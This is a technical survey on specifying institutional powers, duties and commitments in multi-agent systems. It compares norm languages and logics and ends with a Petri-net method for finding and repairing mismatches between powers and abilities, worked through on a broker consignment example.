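C+ is the better language for checking a design before launch, because its explicit states and transitions let designers use other verification tools. It is less suitable for a live system. The Causal Calculator took too long to compile the rules, and had to compile them again when agents joined or new tasks appeared. It also works out every fact at every moment, even when the user only needs one agent's current powers. Since each transition depends only on the current state, the designer has to store relevant history, such as past bids, in that state.

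The Event Calculus program was fast enough for live use and scaled better as agents and rounds were added. It could also use ordinary Prolog rules to decide whether two tasks were similar. But it could only make predictions, and Artikis and Sergot confirm that their later version could not plan or prove properties either. Neither tool could explain why an act was invalid, which a rejected bidder would most want to know.

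A designer might therefore verify the rules in C+ and run them in the Event Calculus, but would then have to check that the two versions agree. In the contract net they differ in at least two ways:

- The C+ version ignores invalid acts, so the late bid cannot occur in it. Because permission coincides with power, no agent in that version ever does anything without permission. A proof about such acts would reveal nothing about the live system.
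- In the Event Calculus, an explorer receives a sanction if its duty to report is still outstanding at the deadline. The C+ rule checks only that the explorer won the task and that the deadline event occurred. It gives the right result only if the clock never issues that event after a report.

### Deciding which powers to grant

A designer can use the four levels to record each power, but not to decide which powers there should be. Sileno and colleagues approach this decision by comparing the institution to an agent, whose desires stand for norms and whose abilities stand for powers.

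They start with ordinary reasoning from ends to means. If C is a condition and A an act, their first rule is

Des⁺(C) ∧ ¬Holds(C) ∧ Holds(causes⁺(A, C)) → Des⁺(A)

In words, if the institution wants C, C does not yet hold, and A would bring it about, the institution should want A. Three further rules cover unwanted outcomes and acts that prevent an outcome. Applied to paying an explorer for a finished report, the four rules work like this:

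1. The market wants the explorer to have the money, and a payment order from the cartographer would achieve this. The cartographer should send one.
2. The market does not want the explorer to receive the money twice, and a repeated order would cause this. The cartographer should not repeat the order.
3. Cancelling a duplicate order would prevent the double payment, so someone should cancel it.
4. Emptying the account would prevent the payment that the market wants, so the cartographer should not empty it.

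These rules produce duties and prohibitions. New powers come from eight rules about creating an instrument, which apply when no suitable act is available. The basic one follows the same reasoning as the marriage example. If the institution wants C, which does not yet hold, and no available act would achieve it, the institution should want any act B that would enable some act A to achieve C.

If the cartographer refuses to pay, the contract-net specification records a sanction but gives nobody the power to get the explorer its money. If the market's operator could authorise a payment server to debit the cartographer's account, that authorisation would be B and the debit A. The rule implies that the operator should grant the server this power.

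The other rules in this group adapt the same reasoning. The operator should avoid anything that would stop the server from acquiring the power. The operator should also not create a way to pay twice, and if nobody can cancel a duplicate order, it should give someone the power to do so. Another group of rules protects existing instruments. The design would have another gap if, for example, the cartographer could revoke the server's authority just before a debit.

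The result depends on how the designer words the desired outcome. If it is "the explorer has the money", the rule for creating an instrument does not apply, because the cartographer's payment order is already available. This holds even if the cartographer is unwilling to send it. The designer has to enter "the explorer has the money even if the cartographer refuses" to discover that a power is missing.

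The rules can also produce conflicting suggestions, such as granting a server the power to debit accounts and withholding that power because the server could take money that nobody owes. Sileno and colleagues leave such conflicts, along with costs and timing, to later work. For now, their method is good for listing missing or dangerous powers, which the designer then has to judge.

### How norm languages represent power

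A designer can write the specification in a language made for norms instead of a general action language. The languages differ in how they represent power, and it is particularly important to check what happens when an agent acts without that power.

*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* introduces eFLINT with an auction, in which the auctioneer creates the winner's duty to pay by ending the bidding. Since an act can create or remove duties, eFLINT needs no separate kind of entry for powers. It does distinguish physical actions, such as raising a hand, from institutional ones, such as placing a bid. The keyword "Syncs with" makes raising a hand count as placing a bid.

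Since the third version of eFLINT, an act without permission still takes effect, and the program reports a violation. This is right for a chair who closes a ballot early. But eFLINT treats the requirement that only an auctioneer may end the bidding in the same way. If a guest ends it, the highest bidder owes the money and the program reports a violation, although the guest's act should have no effect.

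To make the guest's act void, the designer has to put a condition on its effect. The safer condition is only that the actor is the auctioneer. The more obvious one, "When Enabled", cancels the effect if any requirement for the act fails, including those meant only to limit permission, so power and permission would coincide again.

The language also treats a prohibition as the absence of a permission and has no explicit way to rank conflicting norms. If a company's rules permit an act and a regulator prohibits it, the designer has to resolve the conflict before writing the specification.

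A Dutch data-exchange platform has used eFLINT since October 2025 to check transactions against privacy law and its own rules. The company Abykys runs these checks with a newer version of the language, built on an answer set solver. With a 1,543-line specification, this version took 3.7 seconds to evaluate the most complex of four test scenarios, compared with 19.5 seconds for the reference version. The newer version does not yet distinguish physical from institutional actions, so designers have to track the difference themselves.

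InstAL, a language for modelling institutions, also runs on answer set programming. *Governing Governance* (2017) explains that InstAL's rules generate institutional events from observable ones, and that each state contains institutional facts, permissions and obligations. These rules capture how an act takes effect. Marino and colleagues object that InstAL and eFLINT leave the relation between powers and the agents' duties and permissions implicit. Their own model lists powers separately, but uses them only to assess whether an act was legitimate. An act changes the listed duties and powers in the same way whoever performs it, and the model does not specify whether an act without power achieves its intended effect.

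Symboleo is a language designed specifically for contracts. Like eFLINT, it builds on Hohfeld's duties and powers, but it has built-in terms for the state of a contract, which eFLINT users would have to define themselves. A later implementation translates Symboleo specifications into smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain. Symboleo is a natural choice for the sale of a printer, but a more general language would probably be easier to use for the university rules that empower the head of department to buy one.

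*DPCL* (Sileno, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2022) gives power the most prominent place. Each power's entry lists a holder, an action and a consequence. In a library, for example, the holder is a member, the action is borrowing a book, and the consequence is a loan of up to a month. The loan gives the library the power to create a duty to return the book by demanding it back.

DPCL can also represent the act of establishing that a violation has occurred, which the other specifications usually leave to the program. A designer can replace the rule "a late book is a violation" with one that gives the library the power to declare a violation once the book is late. The library gains the power to impose a fine only by making this declaration.

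However, DPCL is a template and not a complete formal language, so designers have to translate their entries into another language to run them. The entry for borrowing does not specify what happens when a non-member walks out with a book, so the translator has to decide whether this creates a loan, a violation, both or neither.

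## How acceptance and commitments turn institutional power into practical power

A designer can specify that a manager's letter dismisses an employee, but other people have to stop the employee's salary and keep them out of the building. *Fictional Expectations and the Ontology of Power* (Menge, 2020) uses this case to explain what the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg called "social alignment". An agent can exercise power over someone only to the extent that other people's actions fit in with the agent's own. A boss, however skilled or strong, can fire an employee only if the human resources department then stops paying them, the guard refuses them entry, the IT department revokes their access to the company server and their colleagues stop working with them.

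### The steps of a dismissal

| Step | In the dismissal | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| An agent performs an act | The manager sends a signed letter | There is nothing to judge |
| The act counts as an institutional one | Under the company's rules, the manager's letter is a dismissal | The letter has no more effect than one from a colleague |
| A new status or commitment arises | The employment ends, and staff who have committed themselves to acting on dismissals must now act on this one | The person is no longer an employee, but nobody has to do anything about it |
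| Others accept the change and adjust their behaviour | HR stops the salary, the guard refuses entry and IT closes the account | The former employee keeps coming to work and getting paid |
| The first agent can do something new | The manager can keep this person out of the building and off the server | The manager has authority over the person's job but no practical means of removing them |

The manager can now refuse entry, but only through the guard. In a Petri net of the office, the agent mapping would therefore list the guard for "refuse entry", but not the manager.

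The manager has some of this practical power before sending any letter. As Menge points out, employees who expect HR and the guard to act on a dismissal have a reason to do what the manager asks, even if they would rather not.

### Acceptance, recognition and compliance

Searle attributes the cooperation of HR and the guard to collective acceptance. On his account, accepting the manager's status gives people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. The guard has a reason to turn the former employee away even if they are friends. Searle counts the grudging acknowledgement of people who feel helpless to change an institution as acceptance, so acceptance does not require approval.

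In *Collective Intentionality and Causal Powers*, Elder-Vass argues that Searle pays too little attention to the group that does the accepting. One person's belief that "we" treat chocolate bars as money does not make them money. They can be money only if an actual group of people takes them in payment because they expect to be able to spend them. Similarly, a sales assistant can sell the company's goods partly because customers correctly believe that handing money to the assistant pays the company.

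Acceptance may also involve less than Searle supposes. According to an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, squirrel pelts become money as soon as people use them as a medium of exchange, without anyone having to declare them money. For the designer, agents' actions are therefore often better evidence of acceptance than the agreements they have signed.

Menge instead criticizes Searle for taking the durability of acceptance for granted. Searle suggests that many institutions are in everybody's interest, but concedes that this doesn't persuasively explain why people go on accepting power, which others can use against their interests. It remains unexplained why the guard keeps cooperating after the manager dismisses the guard's friend.

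Tummolini and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The cognitive and behavioral mediation of institutions*, argue that an institutional act achieves its effects through what a group of people think and do, so other people's behaviour is part of the act itself. When a manager dismisses an employee, the dismissal is therefore a collective act, although everyone involved treats it as the manager's. The group gives the manager an artificial power, which Tummolini and Castelfranchi describe as a sort of collective permission. "Permission" here seems to mean that the others let the act take effect, not that the norms allow it.

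This account usefully separates recognition from compliance. A guard may recognise that someone has lost their job and still let them in. A designer who checks only whether agents acknowledge the manager's status will miss this failure.

### Commitments as the link between agents

Acceptance is too general to show the designer who has to do what. *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* provides a more detailed structure, which Singh developed for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which independent laboratories and researchers share instruments and data. The structure has five types of norm: commitments, authorisations, prohibitions, sanctions and powers. Each norm connects a subject to an object within an organisation, and has an antecedent (when it applies) and a consequent (what it concerns).

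The guard's commitment could look like this:

C(guard, company, company, HR has recorded a dismissal, the guard refuses that person entry)

The guard is the debtor, and the company is both the creditor and the organisation in which the commitment arises. Once HR records a dismissal, the guard satisfies the commitment by refusing the person entry and violates it by letting them in. One norm can also refer to the violation of another, so an organisation can commit to compensating a creditor whose debtor defaults.

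A power has the same five parts. The company empowers the manager to dismiss anyone on the manager's team, and the manager exercises the power by declaring the dismissal. A power can take effect even if its holder lacks permission to use it, as when the chair closes a ballot early. In Singh's example, a system administrator who creates an account without the required approval still admits the new member, although others may later revoke the account.

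Singh counts a power as violated when its holder tries to use it and fails. A power is a privilege for its holder and a liability for whoever grants it, so the grantor is presumably the one in breach. If a company gives a manager the power to dismiss employees, but its records still show someone as employed after the manager dismisses them, the manager has grounds for complaint against the company.

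The specification needs both the norm that determines what the manager can change (the power) and the norms that determine who has to respond (the commitments). If the designer writes only the power, dismissals will be valid but nobody will have agreed to carry them out.

The agents also have to take on these commitments. Adam, Louis and Demolombe, in *Formalising the institutional interpretation of actions in an extended BDI logics*, describe a version by Fornara and Colombetti in which a commitment can begin as "unset" and then lapses if the debtor neither accepts nor fulfils it before a deadline. Adam and colleagues use "commitment" only for what an agent takes on voluntarily, whereas an institution can impose an obligation on someone against their will. An institution may have a rule that turns commitments into obligations. Without such a rule, breaking a commitment may have no set penalty.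 If you promise to lend a friend your car and then refuse, your friend may be angry, but no rule specifies a penalty.

### From a commitment to an indirect power

Carabelea, Boissier and Castelfranchi (2005), in *Using Social Power to Enable Agents to Reason*, formalise the step from another agent's commitment to a new practical power. Applied to the guard and the manager, their definitions work as follows:

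1. The guard is able and permitted to refuse entry, knows this, and can decide to do it.
2. The guard has made a commitment to the manager to refuse entry on request. This gives the manager power over the guard in this respect.
3. The manager knows about the commitment, and so can influence how the guard uses this ability.
4. The manager makes a request, and the guard puts the ability at the manager's disposal.
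5. The manager now has an indirect power: whenever the manager decides that someone must stay out, the guard refuses them entry.

The fourth step is the weakest because the formula makes compliance follow automatically from a request, although Carabelea and colleagues acknowledge that autonomous agents can refuse. They add that nothing ensures an agent will keep a commitment if the group has no norm to enforce it, and they leave open whether such a commitment gives anyone power over the debtor.

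Another formula implies that the guard loses the ability to decide for themselves once they have put it at the manager's disposal. This may be true of some software, but a human guard can still open the door, so an auditor should still list the guard as able to let people in.

A similar derivation works when their roles give the manager authority over the guard, or when a group norm applies to the guard. In the case of a norm, the group has the power and its representative only exercises it. Carabelea and colleagues take an example from Castelfranchi, in which a person surrenders to the institution that a police officer represents, not to the officer. It is therefore usually better for guards to make their commitments to the company than to a particular manager, so that a new manager can rely on them immediately.

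Carabelea and colleagues also suggest why the guard might go on cooperating. An agent that joins a group lets others direct some of its behaviour, but gains resources, permissions and sometimes authority over other members. Its main gain is security, because the norms that bind it also bind everyone else. The system that requires the guard to turn a friend away also requires the company to pay the guard's wages. This partly answers Menge's complaint about Searle, although it will not persuade an agent that loses more than it gains by belonging to the group.

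### A logic of what groups accept

Emiliano Lorini and colleagues developed acceptance logic to describe institutions that depend on their members' attitudes. Its basic formula, [C : x]φ, means that the agents in group C accept φ while functioning together as members of institution x. It differs from coalition logic's [C]φ, which concerns what a group can force to happen. *The logic of acceptance* describes the aim as a system whose agents can create, maintain and change their own institutions without an external designer.

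Accepting something as a member of a group is different from believing it. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, give the example of a lawyer who accepts in court that a client is innocent but believes the client is guilty. Acceptance is also public within the group. If a group accepts something, all its members believe that it does, believe that the others believe this, and so on.

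Suppose that all the staff, acting as staff, accept two things: that a signed letter from the manager dismisses the person it names, and that the manager has signed a letter naming Kim. The logic then gives two results:

1. The staff accept that the company has dismissed Kim, because a group accepts the logical consequences of what it accepts.
2. The guard, acting as a member of staff, accepts it too, because whatever a functioning group accepts, its subgroups also accept.

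The logic does not imply that the guard will refuse Kim entry. Adam and colleagues object that acceptance logic has no operators for actions and therefore cannot express power. Later work added announcements, which are events in which agents learn something. In *On the Dynamics of Institutional Agreements* (2008), an announcement reduces the set of possible worlds that a group accepts. If no worlds remain, the members stop identifying with the institution and need a way to rejoin it. This describes how an institution can lose its members, but the designer still needs commitments to represent what the guard must do.

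Adam and colleagues also point out that, in acceptance logic, every agent is always aware of every institutional fact. This is reasonable for a group of friends playing a game, but not for a legal system. A guard who was on holiday when the manager dismissed Kim may not know about it. They instead use an operator for what an institution has officially established and stored in its registry. HR's record can then make Kim's dismissal official before the guard hears of it, and the company can require guards to check the record at the start of each shift.

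### Officials who recognise institutional facts

In *Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2006) argue that many institutional facts do not follow directly from brute facts. An agent acting on behalf of the normative system must first recognise the institutional facts.

In one of their examples, a driver goes through a red light. Under a simple counts-as rule, this is immediately a violation, even on an empty road at night. In practice, the driver doesn't have to pay a fine until a police officer recognises the violation, so the institutional fact that has practical consequences depends on the officer's act.

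Boella and van der Torre call this relation delegation of power. It combines a counts-as rule, which gives the officer's act its institutional effect, with the normative system's goal that the fact in question be treated as an institutional fact. Ordinary institutional empowerment makes an agent's act count as an act of the system, but involves no such goal. If the system delegated only a goal, the officer would have the task of dealing with violations without the power to establish them.

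Representing the goal separately from the power helps the designer distinguish two kinds of mistake. If the officer sees the car and does nothing, the goal remains unfulfilled and no violation is recorded. If the officer fines a driver who did stop, he or she has used the power without serving the goal, and the fine may stand until somebody overturns it.

An HR clerk can similarly delay or effectively block the dismissal by not recording it, if payroll and the guard act only on the clerk's record. The designer should therefore include the clerk's act as a separate power, with a duty to exercise it and a substitute for when the clerk is away. A rule that derives the dismissal directly from the manager's letter is a reasonable simplification only if the clerk reliably makes the entry.

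### How physical control supports institutional power

Practical ability can also help create and sustain institutional power. In the simplest case, as in the logic of Herzig and colleagues, an agent can exercise a power only if it has a certain practical ability. For example, someone who holds down a bidder's arm at an auction prevents the bid without changing any rule.

An agent's ability can also be a reason to give it a power. Carabelea and colleagues suggest that a group should check whether a candidate could achieve a role's goals before letting them take on the role. For example, a hospital appoints surgeons who can already operate.

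Control can then sustain acceptance. On Menge's reading of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a sovereign has a right to rule only if she can keep the peace and protect her subjects. A manager's authority depends on control in a similar but weaker way. If dismissed employees keep turning up for work, the staff may eventually stop taking dismissal letters seriously. A working lock on the door helps prevent this by keeping dismissed employees out.

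Physical force still depends on some acceptance. Menge notes that even a conqueror needs some people to cooperate in forcing others to submit. With force, acceptance by a small group, such as an army, can be enough to make a much larger group comply. Physical control also does not always lead to authority, as with the insolvent broker, who had the goods and the till but no power to sell.

Roversi argues that separating the normative and causal sides of legal institutions seriously limits our understanding of how they regulate behaviour. Designers can still record institutional power and ability separately, as long as they also record how each depends on the other.

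### Whether the account is circular

The manager has practical power because the staff act on dismissals, and they do so because they think the manager has power. Menge accepts this circularity as part of how power works. People act as if the power already existed independently of their support, and by doing so they help to create it. Each person is nearly right that the power doesn't depend on their own support. If a single guard stopped believing in the manager's power, it would usually survive because everyone else would still act on dismissals.

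An example from Herzig and Lorini shows why the circle is not a logical fault. Several agents have to attack an enemy together. Each attacks if and only if it believes that the others will, and they commonly believe this about one another. So they all attack exactly when they commonly believe that everyone will.

If HR, the guard and IT reason in the same way about dismissals, there are two stable situations. Either everyone acts because everyone expects the others to act, or nobody acts because nobody expects the others to. The logic does not determine which will occur. The same structure may help explain why institutions that seem permanent can fail quickly. Searle says the Soviet empire collapsed in 1989 when people no longer accepted its system of statuses.

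A designer therefore has to establish common belief in the rule among the agents first. Herzig and Lorini note that public announcements can do this, so one way is to announce the rule to all the agents at once. Private messages with the same content may not be enough, because each agent would know the rule without knowing that the others know it.

### Powers that nobody heeds

Suppose the manager dismisses Kim, but HR keeps paying Kim and the guard keeps opening the door. Menge defines power as an ability to reliably affect what others do, so a manager whose dismissals always end this way has no power to dismiss. On Adam and colleagues' approach, the manager has the power as long as the institution's rules confer it. In acceptance logic, Kim's dismissal stands as long as the staff accept it in their role as staff, even if they don't act on it.

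Most of this disagreement disappears if the designer separates institutional from operational power. The manager can change Kim's status but cannot make Kim leave. Kim's status may matter later, for example if a court orders Kim to return the salary.

Continued neglect is harder to classify. If staff ignored every dismissal for ten years, it would be hard to argue that they still accepted the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that obedience is necessary for wielding authority, though not for every institutional role. No formalism described here specifies when disregard becomes loss of acceptance. A designer can at least log how often other agents act on each power and review those they regularly ignore.

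### Groups that accept different things

Institutions can disagree without causing a contradiction. In an example from Herzig and Lorini, three people accept the President as the supreme authority while acting as French citizens, and the Pope while acting as Catholics. In a commercial example from Adam and colleagues, a salesman offers a client a very low price. The rules of trade permit the offer and make it binding on his company, but the company forbids its staff to sell at a loss, so he may face a sanction. The designer only has to state the institution in which each fact holds, as the subscript does in Jones and Sergot's conditional.

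Disagreement within one institution is more serious. Agents 1 and 2 may recognise each other as the owners of a property while agents 3 and 4 recognise each other as its owners. Acceptance logic can represent both groups, and that the four do not recognise one another as joint owners, but it does not settle who owns the property. For that, the agents need a rule they all accept, or an official whose decision they all accept.

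Majority voting does not always solve the problem. Herzig and Lorini describe a committee that admits a student to a PhD programme if and only if the student is good at both mathematics and English writing:

| | Good at mathematics | Good at English writing | Admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

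The majority's views on the two subjects imply that the committee should admit the student, but a majority opposes admission. Herzig and Lorini prove that the three judges cannot accept the admission rule, hold these opinions, apply majority voting to all three questions and still function as a committee. The designer could let them vote only on the two subjects or only on admission. Another option is a leader rule, under which the group accepts whatever its leaders all accept. This resolves disputes among the other members but not among the leaders.

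### Software that executes rules automatically

A company could connect its personnel database to payroll, the door locks and the server. When HR enters a dismissal, the software stops the employee's salary, cancels their badge and closes their account, whether or not the guard accepts the dismissal. The software replaces the staff's commitments for these steps.

Singh's design regiments interactions inside an organisation in the same way. It cannot block actions outside the organisation, such as publishing borrowed data on another website, so it relies on prohibitions and sanctions for those. The company's software likewise cannot stop colleagues from sharing their work with Kim over lunch.

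The software also needs people to keep it running and not override it. Elder-Vass's argument about chocolate bars applies to digital tokens as well. A program can guarantee that only the holder of a token can transfer it, but it cannot make a shop accept the token in payment. Automatic execution therefore means that people don't need to accept each act inside the software, but they still have to accept the system and its results outside it.

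Enforcement by software also removes a check. A guard who receives a suspicious dismissal notice can call the manager before turning Kim away, but if an intruder enters the same notice in the database, the software locks Kim out immediately.

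## Checking that powers and abilities match, and repairing mismatches

If software closes an employee's account as soon as HR records a dismissal, the employee's status and abilities change together. In most systems they can change separately, as when a broker goes bankrupt but still has the goods. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, by Marino and colleagues, describes how to find mismatches between the two before a system goes live. The designer combines a Petri net of what agents can do with a list of their powers and duties, works out how both change as agents act, and compares them in every situation that can arise.

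### The governed net

The operational part of the model is a Petri net N with an agent mapping m_A and an initial marking M₀. The institutional part consists of a state and a policy.

The institutional state, I, is the set of positions in force at a given moment. Each position has a type, a holder and a transition. For example, pow(B, sell) means broker B has the institutional power to sell, and duty(B, sell) means B has a duty to sell.

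The policy, Π, is a set of reactive rules. Each rule specifies a transition, a position, and whether the transition activates or deactivates that position. For example, the rule (bankrupt, deact, pow(B, sell)) ends the broker's power to sell when the broker goes bankrupt. Some rules apply at the start and set the initial positions.

Together these make up a governed net, G = (N, m_A, Π, M₀). A configuration (M, I) gives the marking and the positions at one moment. When a transition t fires, both change:

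(M, I) → (M′, upd(I, t))

M′ is the marking that the Petri net produces in the usual way. The update upd(I, t) removes the positions that the rules for t deactivate and adds those that they activate. RC(G) is the set of reachable configurations, those that some sequence of firings can produce from the start. This set is finite if the number of tokens in each place is bounded and the number of possible positions is finite.

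The marking alone determines whether transition t can fire, so an agent may be able to perform an act without having the power to do so. The update depends only on t, so the act changes the positions in the same way whether or not the agent had the power.

### Groundedness and legitimacy

Marino and colleagues apply two tests to each reachable configuration. Groundedness requires that agents can still exercise their powers and fulfil their duties:

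φ(a, t) ∈ I ⇒ a ∈ m_A(t) and t is realisable at M

Here φ stands for a power or a duty. If agent a has a power or duty concerning t, the agent mapping must list a for t, and some sequence of firings from the current marking must lead to a marking where t can fire.

Legitimacy requires a power behind every present ability:

can_M(a, t) ⇒ pow(a, t) ∈ I

If a can fire t now, a must have the power to do so now. A configuration is aligned if it passes both tests, and a design is aligned if all its reachable configurations are.

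Groundedness depends on what may become possible later, while legitimacy depends only on what is possible now. A broker waiting for the owner's instruction therefore has a grounded power to sell, even though the sale cannot happen yet. Neither test covers permission, so if the broker has promised to wait until Friday, selling on Thursday breaks the promise but passes both tests.

### The consignment as a governed net

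In the consignment example, an owner entrusts goods to a broker, and a creditor may seize them if the broker goes bankrupt. The net can be written out with one token for each fact:

| Transition | Who can fire it | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| instruct | Owner | not instructed | instructed |
| terminate | Owner | active | terminated |
| bankrupt | Creditor | solvent | insolvent |
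| seize | Creditor | insolvent, goods | seized |
| sell | Broker | instructed, active, goods | sold |

The place "active" represents the broker's mandate. The net starts with one token each in "not instructed", "active", "solvent" and "goods". This version of the net has 14 reachable markings, few enough to check by hand.

These rules determine who has a power or duty to sell or seize the goods:

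- At the start, the broker has the power to sell.
- "Instruct" gives the broker a duty to sell.
- "Sell" ends that duty.
- "Terminate" ends the broker's power to sell.
- "Bankrupt" also ends the broker's power to sell, and gives the creditor the power to seize the goods.
- "Seize" ends the creditor's power to seize them.

The owner and the creditor also have powers over their other acts, which the tables below leave out.

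### Three runs that end in a mismatch

In the simplest run, the owner gives the instruction and the broker sells the goods:

| After | Tokens | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | not instructed, active, solvent, goods | pow(B, sell) |
| instruct | instructed, active, solvent, goods | pow(B, sell), duty(B, sell) |
| sell | solvent, sold | pow(B, sell) |

The broker has fulfilled the duty but still has the power to sell. Since nothing can return the goods to the broker, "sell" is no longer realisable and the power is ungrounded. The policy ends this power only if the owner terminates the arrangement or the broker goes bankrupt, and a successful sale involves neither. Anyone who consults a register of powers to find a supplier will therefore find a broker who no longer has the goods.

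In the next run, the broker goes bankrupt before selling. The run can continue with the creditor seizing the goods, which produces a different mismatch:

| After | Tokens | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | not instructed, active, solvent, goods | pow(B, sell) |
| instruct | instructed, active, solvent, goods | pow(B, sell), duty(B, sell) |
| bankrupt | instructed, active, insolvent, goods | duty(B, sell), pow(C, seize) |
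| seize | instructed, active, seized | duty(B, sell) |

After "bankrupt", the broker no longer has the power to sell, but all three tokens needed for a sale are still in place. Marino and colleagues call this an illegitimate ability. Nobody has misbehaved so far. If the broker now sells the goods, the creditor's power to seize them becomes ungrounded as well.

The bankrupt broker also still has a duty to sell, although it no longer has the power to do so. The groundedness test misses this mismatch because the broker is still able to sell, and the test compares positions with abilities, not with each other. The legitimacy test flags the configuration, but only because of the broker's ability, so a designer who reads that result should check the duty too.

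After "seize", the broker can no longer sell without authority because the goods are gone. But the duty remains, and it is ungrounded because the broker cannot fulfil it.

The order of events affects when a mismatch appears. If the broker goes bankrupt before receiving the instruction, it has neither the power nor the ability to sell, so there is no mismatch yet. The owner's instruction then gives the broker the ability but not the power, which creates a mismatch. The method covers every reachable configuration because a designer who checked only what happens at bankruptcy would miss this case.

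### Why rules cannot remove an ability

A designer might try to stop the bankrupt broker by adding more rules. Marino and colleagues prove that this cannot work within their model, because the reachable markings are the same under every policy. The proof has two directions:

1. Every run of the governed net is also a run of the plain Petri net, because a transition needs the same tokens in both. Ignoring the positions leaves an ordinary firing sequence.
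2. Every firing sequence of the plain net is also a run of the governed net. One can start with the initial positions and update them after each firing, and no update ever blocks the next transition.

An agent's abilities depend only on the net, the marking and the agent mapping, so changing the policy does not change the reachable abilities.

Marino and colleagues compare this with supervisory control, a theory of systems that change through separate events, such as a machine starting or breaking down. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham say its main advantage is that it separates the uncontrolled system from the control added to it. A supervisor can prevent some events, such as a machine starting, but not others, such as a breakdown. The policy in a governed net can only monitor events and determine when positions begin and end, so it cannot prevent any event.

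The result concerns only what agents can do, and they may choose not to do it. A broker who hears about the rule and respects it will stop selling. Rules can also restrict ability if somebody connects them to a physical device, such as a till that checks a register of mandates before each sale. The designer then has to include this check in the net, as a token that "sell" needs.

### Which part of the model to repair

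Each test has the form "if A, then B", so a mismatch means that A is true and B is false. The designer can make A false, which Marino and colleagues call a reduction, or make B true, which they call an expansion. Their main theorem states which part of the model each repair changes:

| Mismatch | Reduction | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Ability without power | Remove the ability, by changing the net or the agent mapping | Confer the power, by changing the policy |
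| Power or duty that the holder cannot exercise or fulfil | End the position, by changing the policy | Make the act possible, by changing the net or the agent mapping |

The theorem follows quickly from the definitions and the previous result, but a designer can use it to choose a repair. Under reduction, an ability without power needs an operational repair, such as taking away a key, and an empty power or duty needs a new rule.

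Marino and colleagues accept only reductions unless there is an independent reason for an expansion. If a designer responded to the bankruptcy problem by letting bankrupt brokers keep their power to sell, the configuration would pass the legitimacy test, but the owner's goods would be no safer. Sometimes an expansion is the right choice. If a building's barriers make a resident's right to leave useless, the designer should open the barriers rather than abolish the right. A designer cannot use the tests to choose between a reduction and an expansion, because they detect only a mismatch between the two parts of the model.

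A designer could also prevent the unfulfillable duty by making the creditor unable to seize the goods. That would remove an ability that the creditor has the power to exercise, so it is not a reduction in this sense.

### The repaired consignment

Marino and colleagues repair the example by hand, keeping the initial marking. They make two changes to the net:

- "Bankrupt" now consumes the token in "active". "Sell" and "terminate" consume it too, so only one of the three can happen.
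- "Instruct" now needs the token in "active" but puts it back. The owner therefore cannot give an instruction once the mandate has ended.

They also add the rule (sell, deact, pow(B, sell)), which ends the broker's power when the goods are sold. "Sell", "terminate" and "bankrupt" now each end the broker's duty to sell and all the powers that agents had at the start. "Bankrupt" still gives the creditor the power to seize the goods.

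After the instruction, the repaired design can develop in three ways:

| After "instruct", then | Tokens | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| sell | solvent, sold | none |
| terminate | instructed, solvent, goods, terminated | none |
| bankrupt | instructed, insolvent, goods | pow(C, seize) |
| bankrupt, seize | instructed, seized | none |

The bankrupt broker keeps the goods but loses the token it needs to sell them. Selling the goods no longer leaves behind a power that cannot be exercised, and seizing them no longer leaves a duty that cannot be fulfilled. Every reachable configuration is now aligned. In the written-out version, the number of reachable markings falls from 14 to 9.

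The repair works in practice only if moving the token in "active" represents something that prevents a sale. A mandate is an institutional fact, and losing it does not physically stop the broker from handing goods to customers. If the token only records that the mandate exists, moving it changes only the diagram. Before relying on the repair, the designer has to implement it, for example with a till that stops working when the bankruptcy court updates its register, or by having somebody collect the goods the same day.

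The repaired net also cannot represent a broker going bankrupt after a sale, because the sale consumes the only token in "active". Real brokers can go bankrupt at that point, perhaps before passing the money on to the owner. The net is reasonable if "bankrupt" means only a bankruptcy that interrupts the consignment. To cover later bankruptcies, the designer could add a separate transition with its own powers and its own rules about the sale money.

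### Preserving the intended outcomes

An aligned design is not necessarily useful. A net with no transitions and no positions passes both tests because there is nothing to compare. A designer could align the consignment by deleting the sale along with the broker's power and duty to make it, but then nobody could sell the goods.

Marino and colleagues therefore require the designer to list the outcomes that a repair must preserve. Each outcome must be achieved in at least one reachable final configuration. In the consignment, it must remain possible for the goods to be sold, for the owner to terminate the arrangement, and for the creditor to seize the goods. The repaired net meets all three conditions.

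This requirement is fairly weak, since a design meets it as long as each outcome can occur in some run. Suppose the designer adds a fire to the repaired net. No agent can start it, it can break out only while the mandate is active, and it consumes the tokens in both "goods" and "active". Afterwards nobody can sell the goods, seize them or terminate the arrangement, and new rules end everyone's positions. All three outcomes are still possible in runs without a fire, so the design still meets the requirement. But a run with a fire ends in none of them, and nobody has specified what the broker then owes the owner.

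Supervisory control has a stricter condition that would reveal this gap. Ramadge and Wonham call a system nonblocking if every possible sequence of events can be extended to complete a task. One of their examples is a machine that is idle, working or broken. If returning to idle counts as completing a task, the machine is nonblocking, because it can always return to idle by finishing its work or being repaired. The consignment with a fire is blocking, because once the goods have burned, no further event leads to any of the three outcomes. A designer should also run this check, then either accept the dead ends or add a procedure for them, such as an insurance claim.

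Marino and colleagues leave open how to find the least restrictive repair automatically. Ramadge and Wonham report that algorithms can solve the basic problems of supervisory control in time polynomial in the number of states, but this number can grow exponentially with the number of processes running side by side. For example, ten unrelated consignments with 14 markings each have about 289 billion joint markings. The designer can check consignments separately if they are unrelated, but not if they depend on each other, such as when one broker holds all the goods and a single bankruptcy affects every owner.

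Efficient checking of governed nets also remains future work. *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios* (2025) provides a model checker for eFLINT, a program that searches the possible runs of a specification for a property. A designer could use it to look for runs in which a bankrupt broker can still sell, but would have to write the abilities and the mismatch into the specification.

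### When an act without power still takes effect

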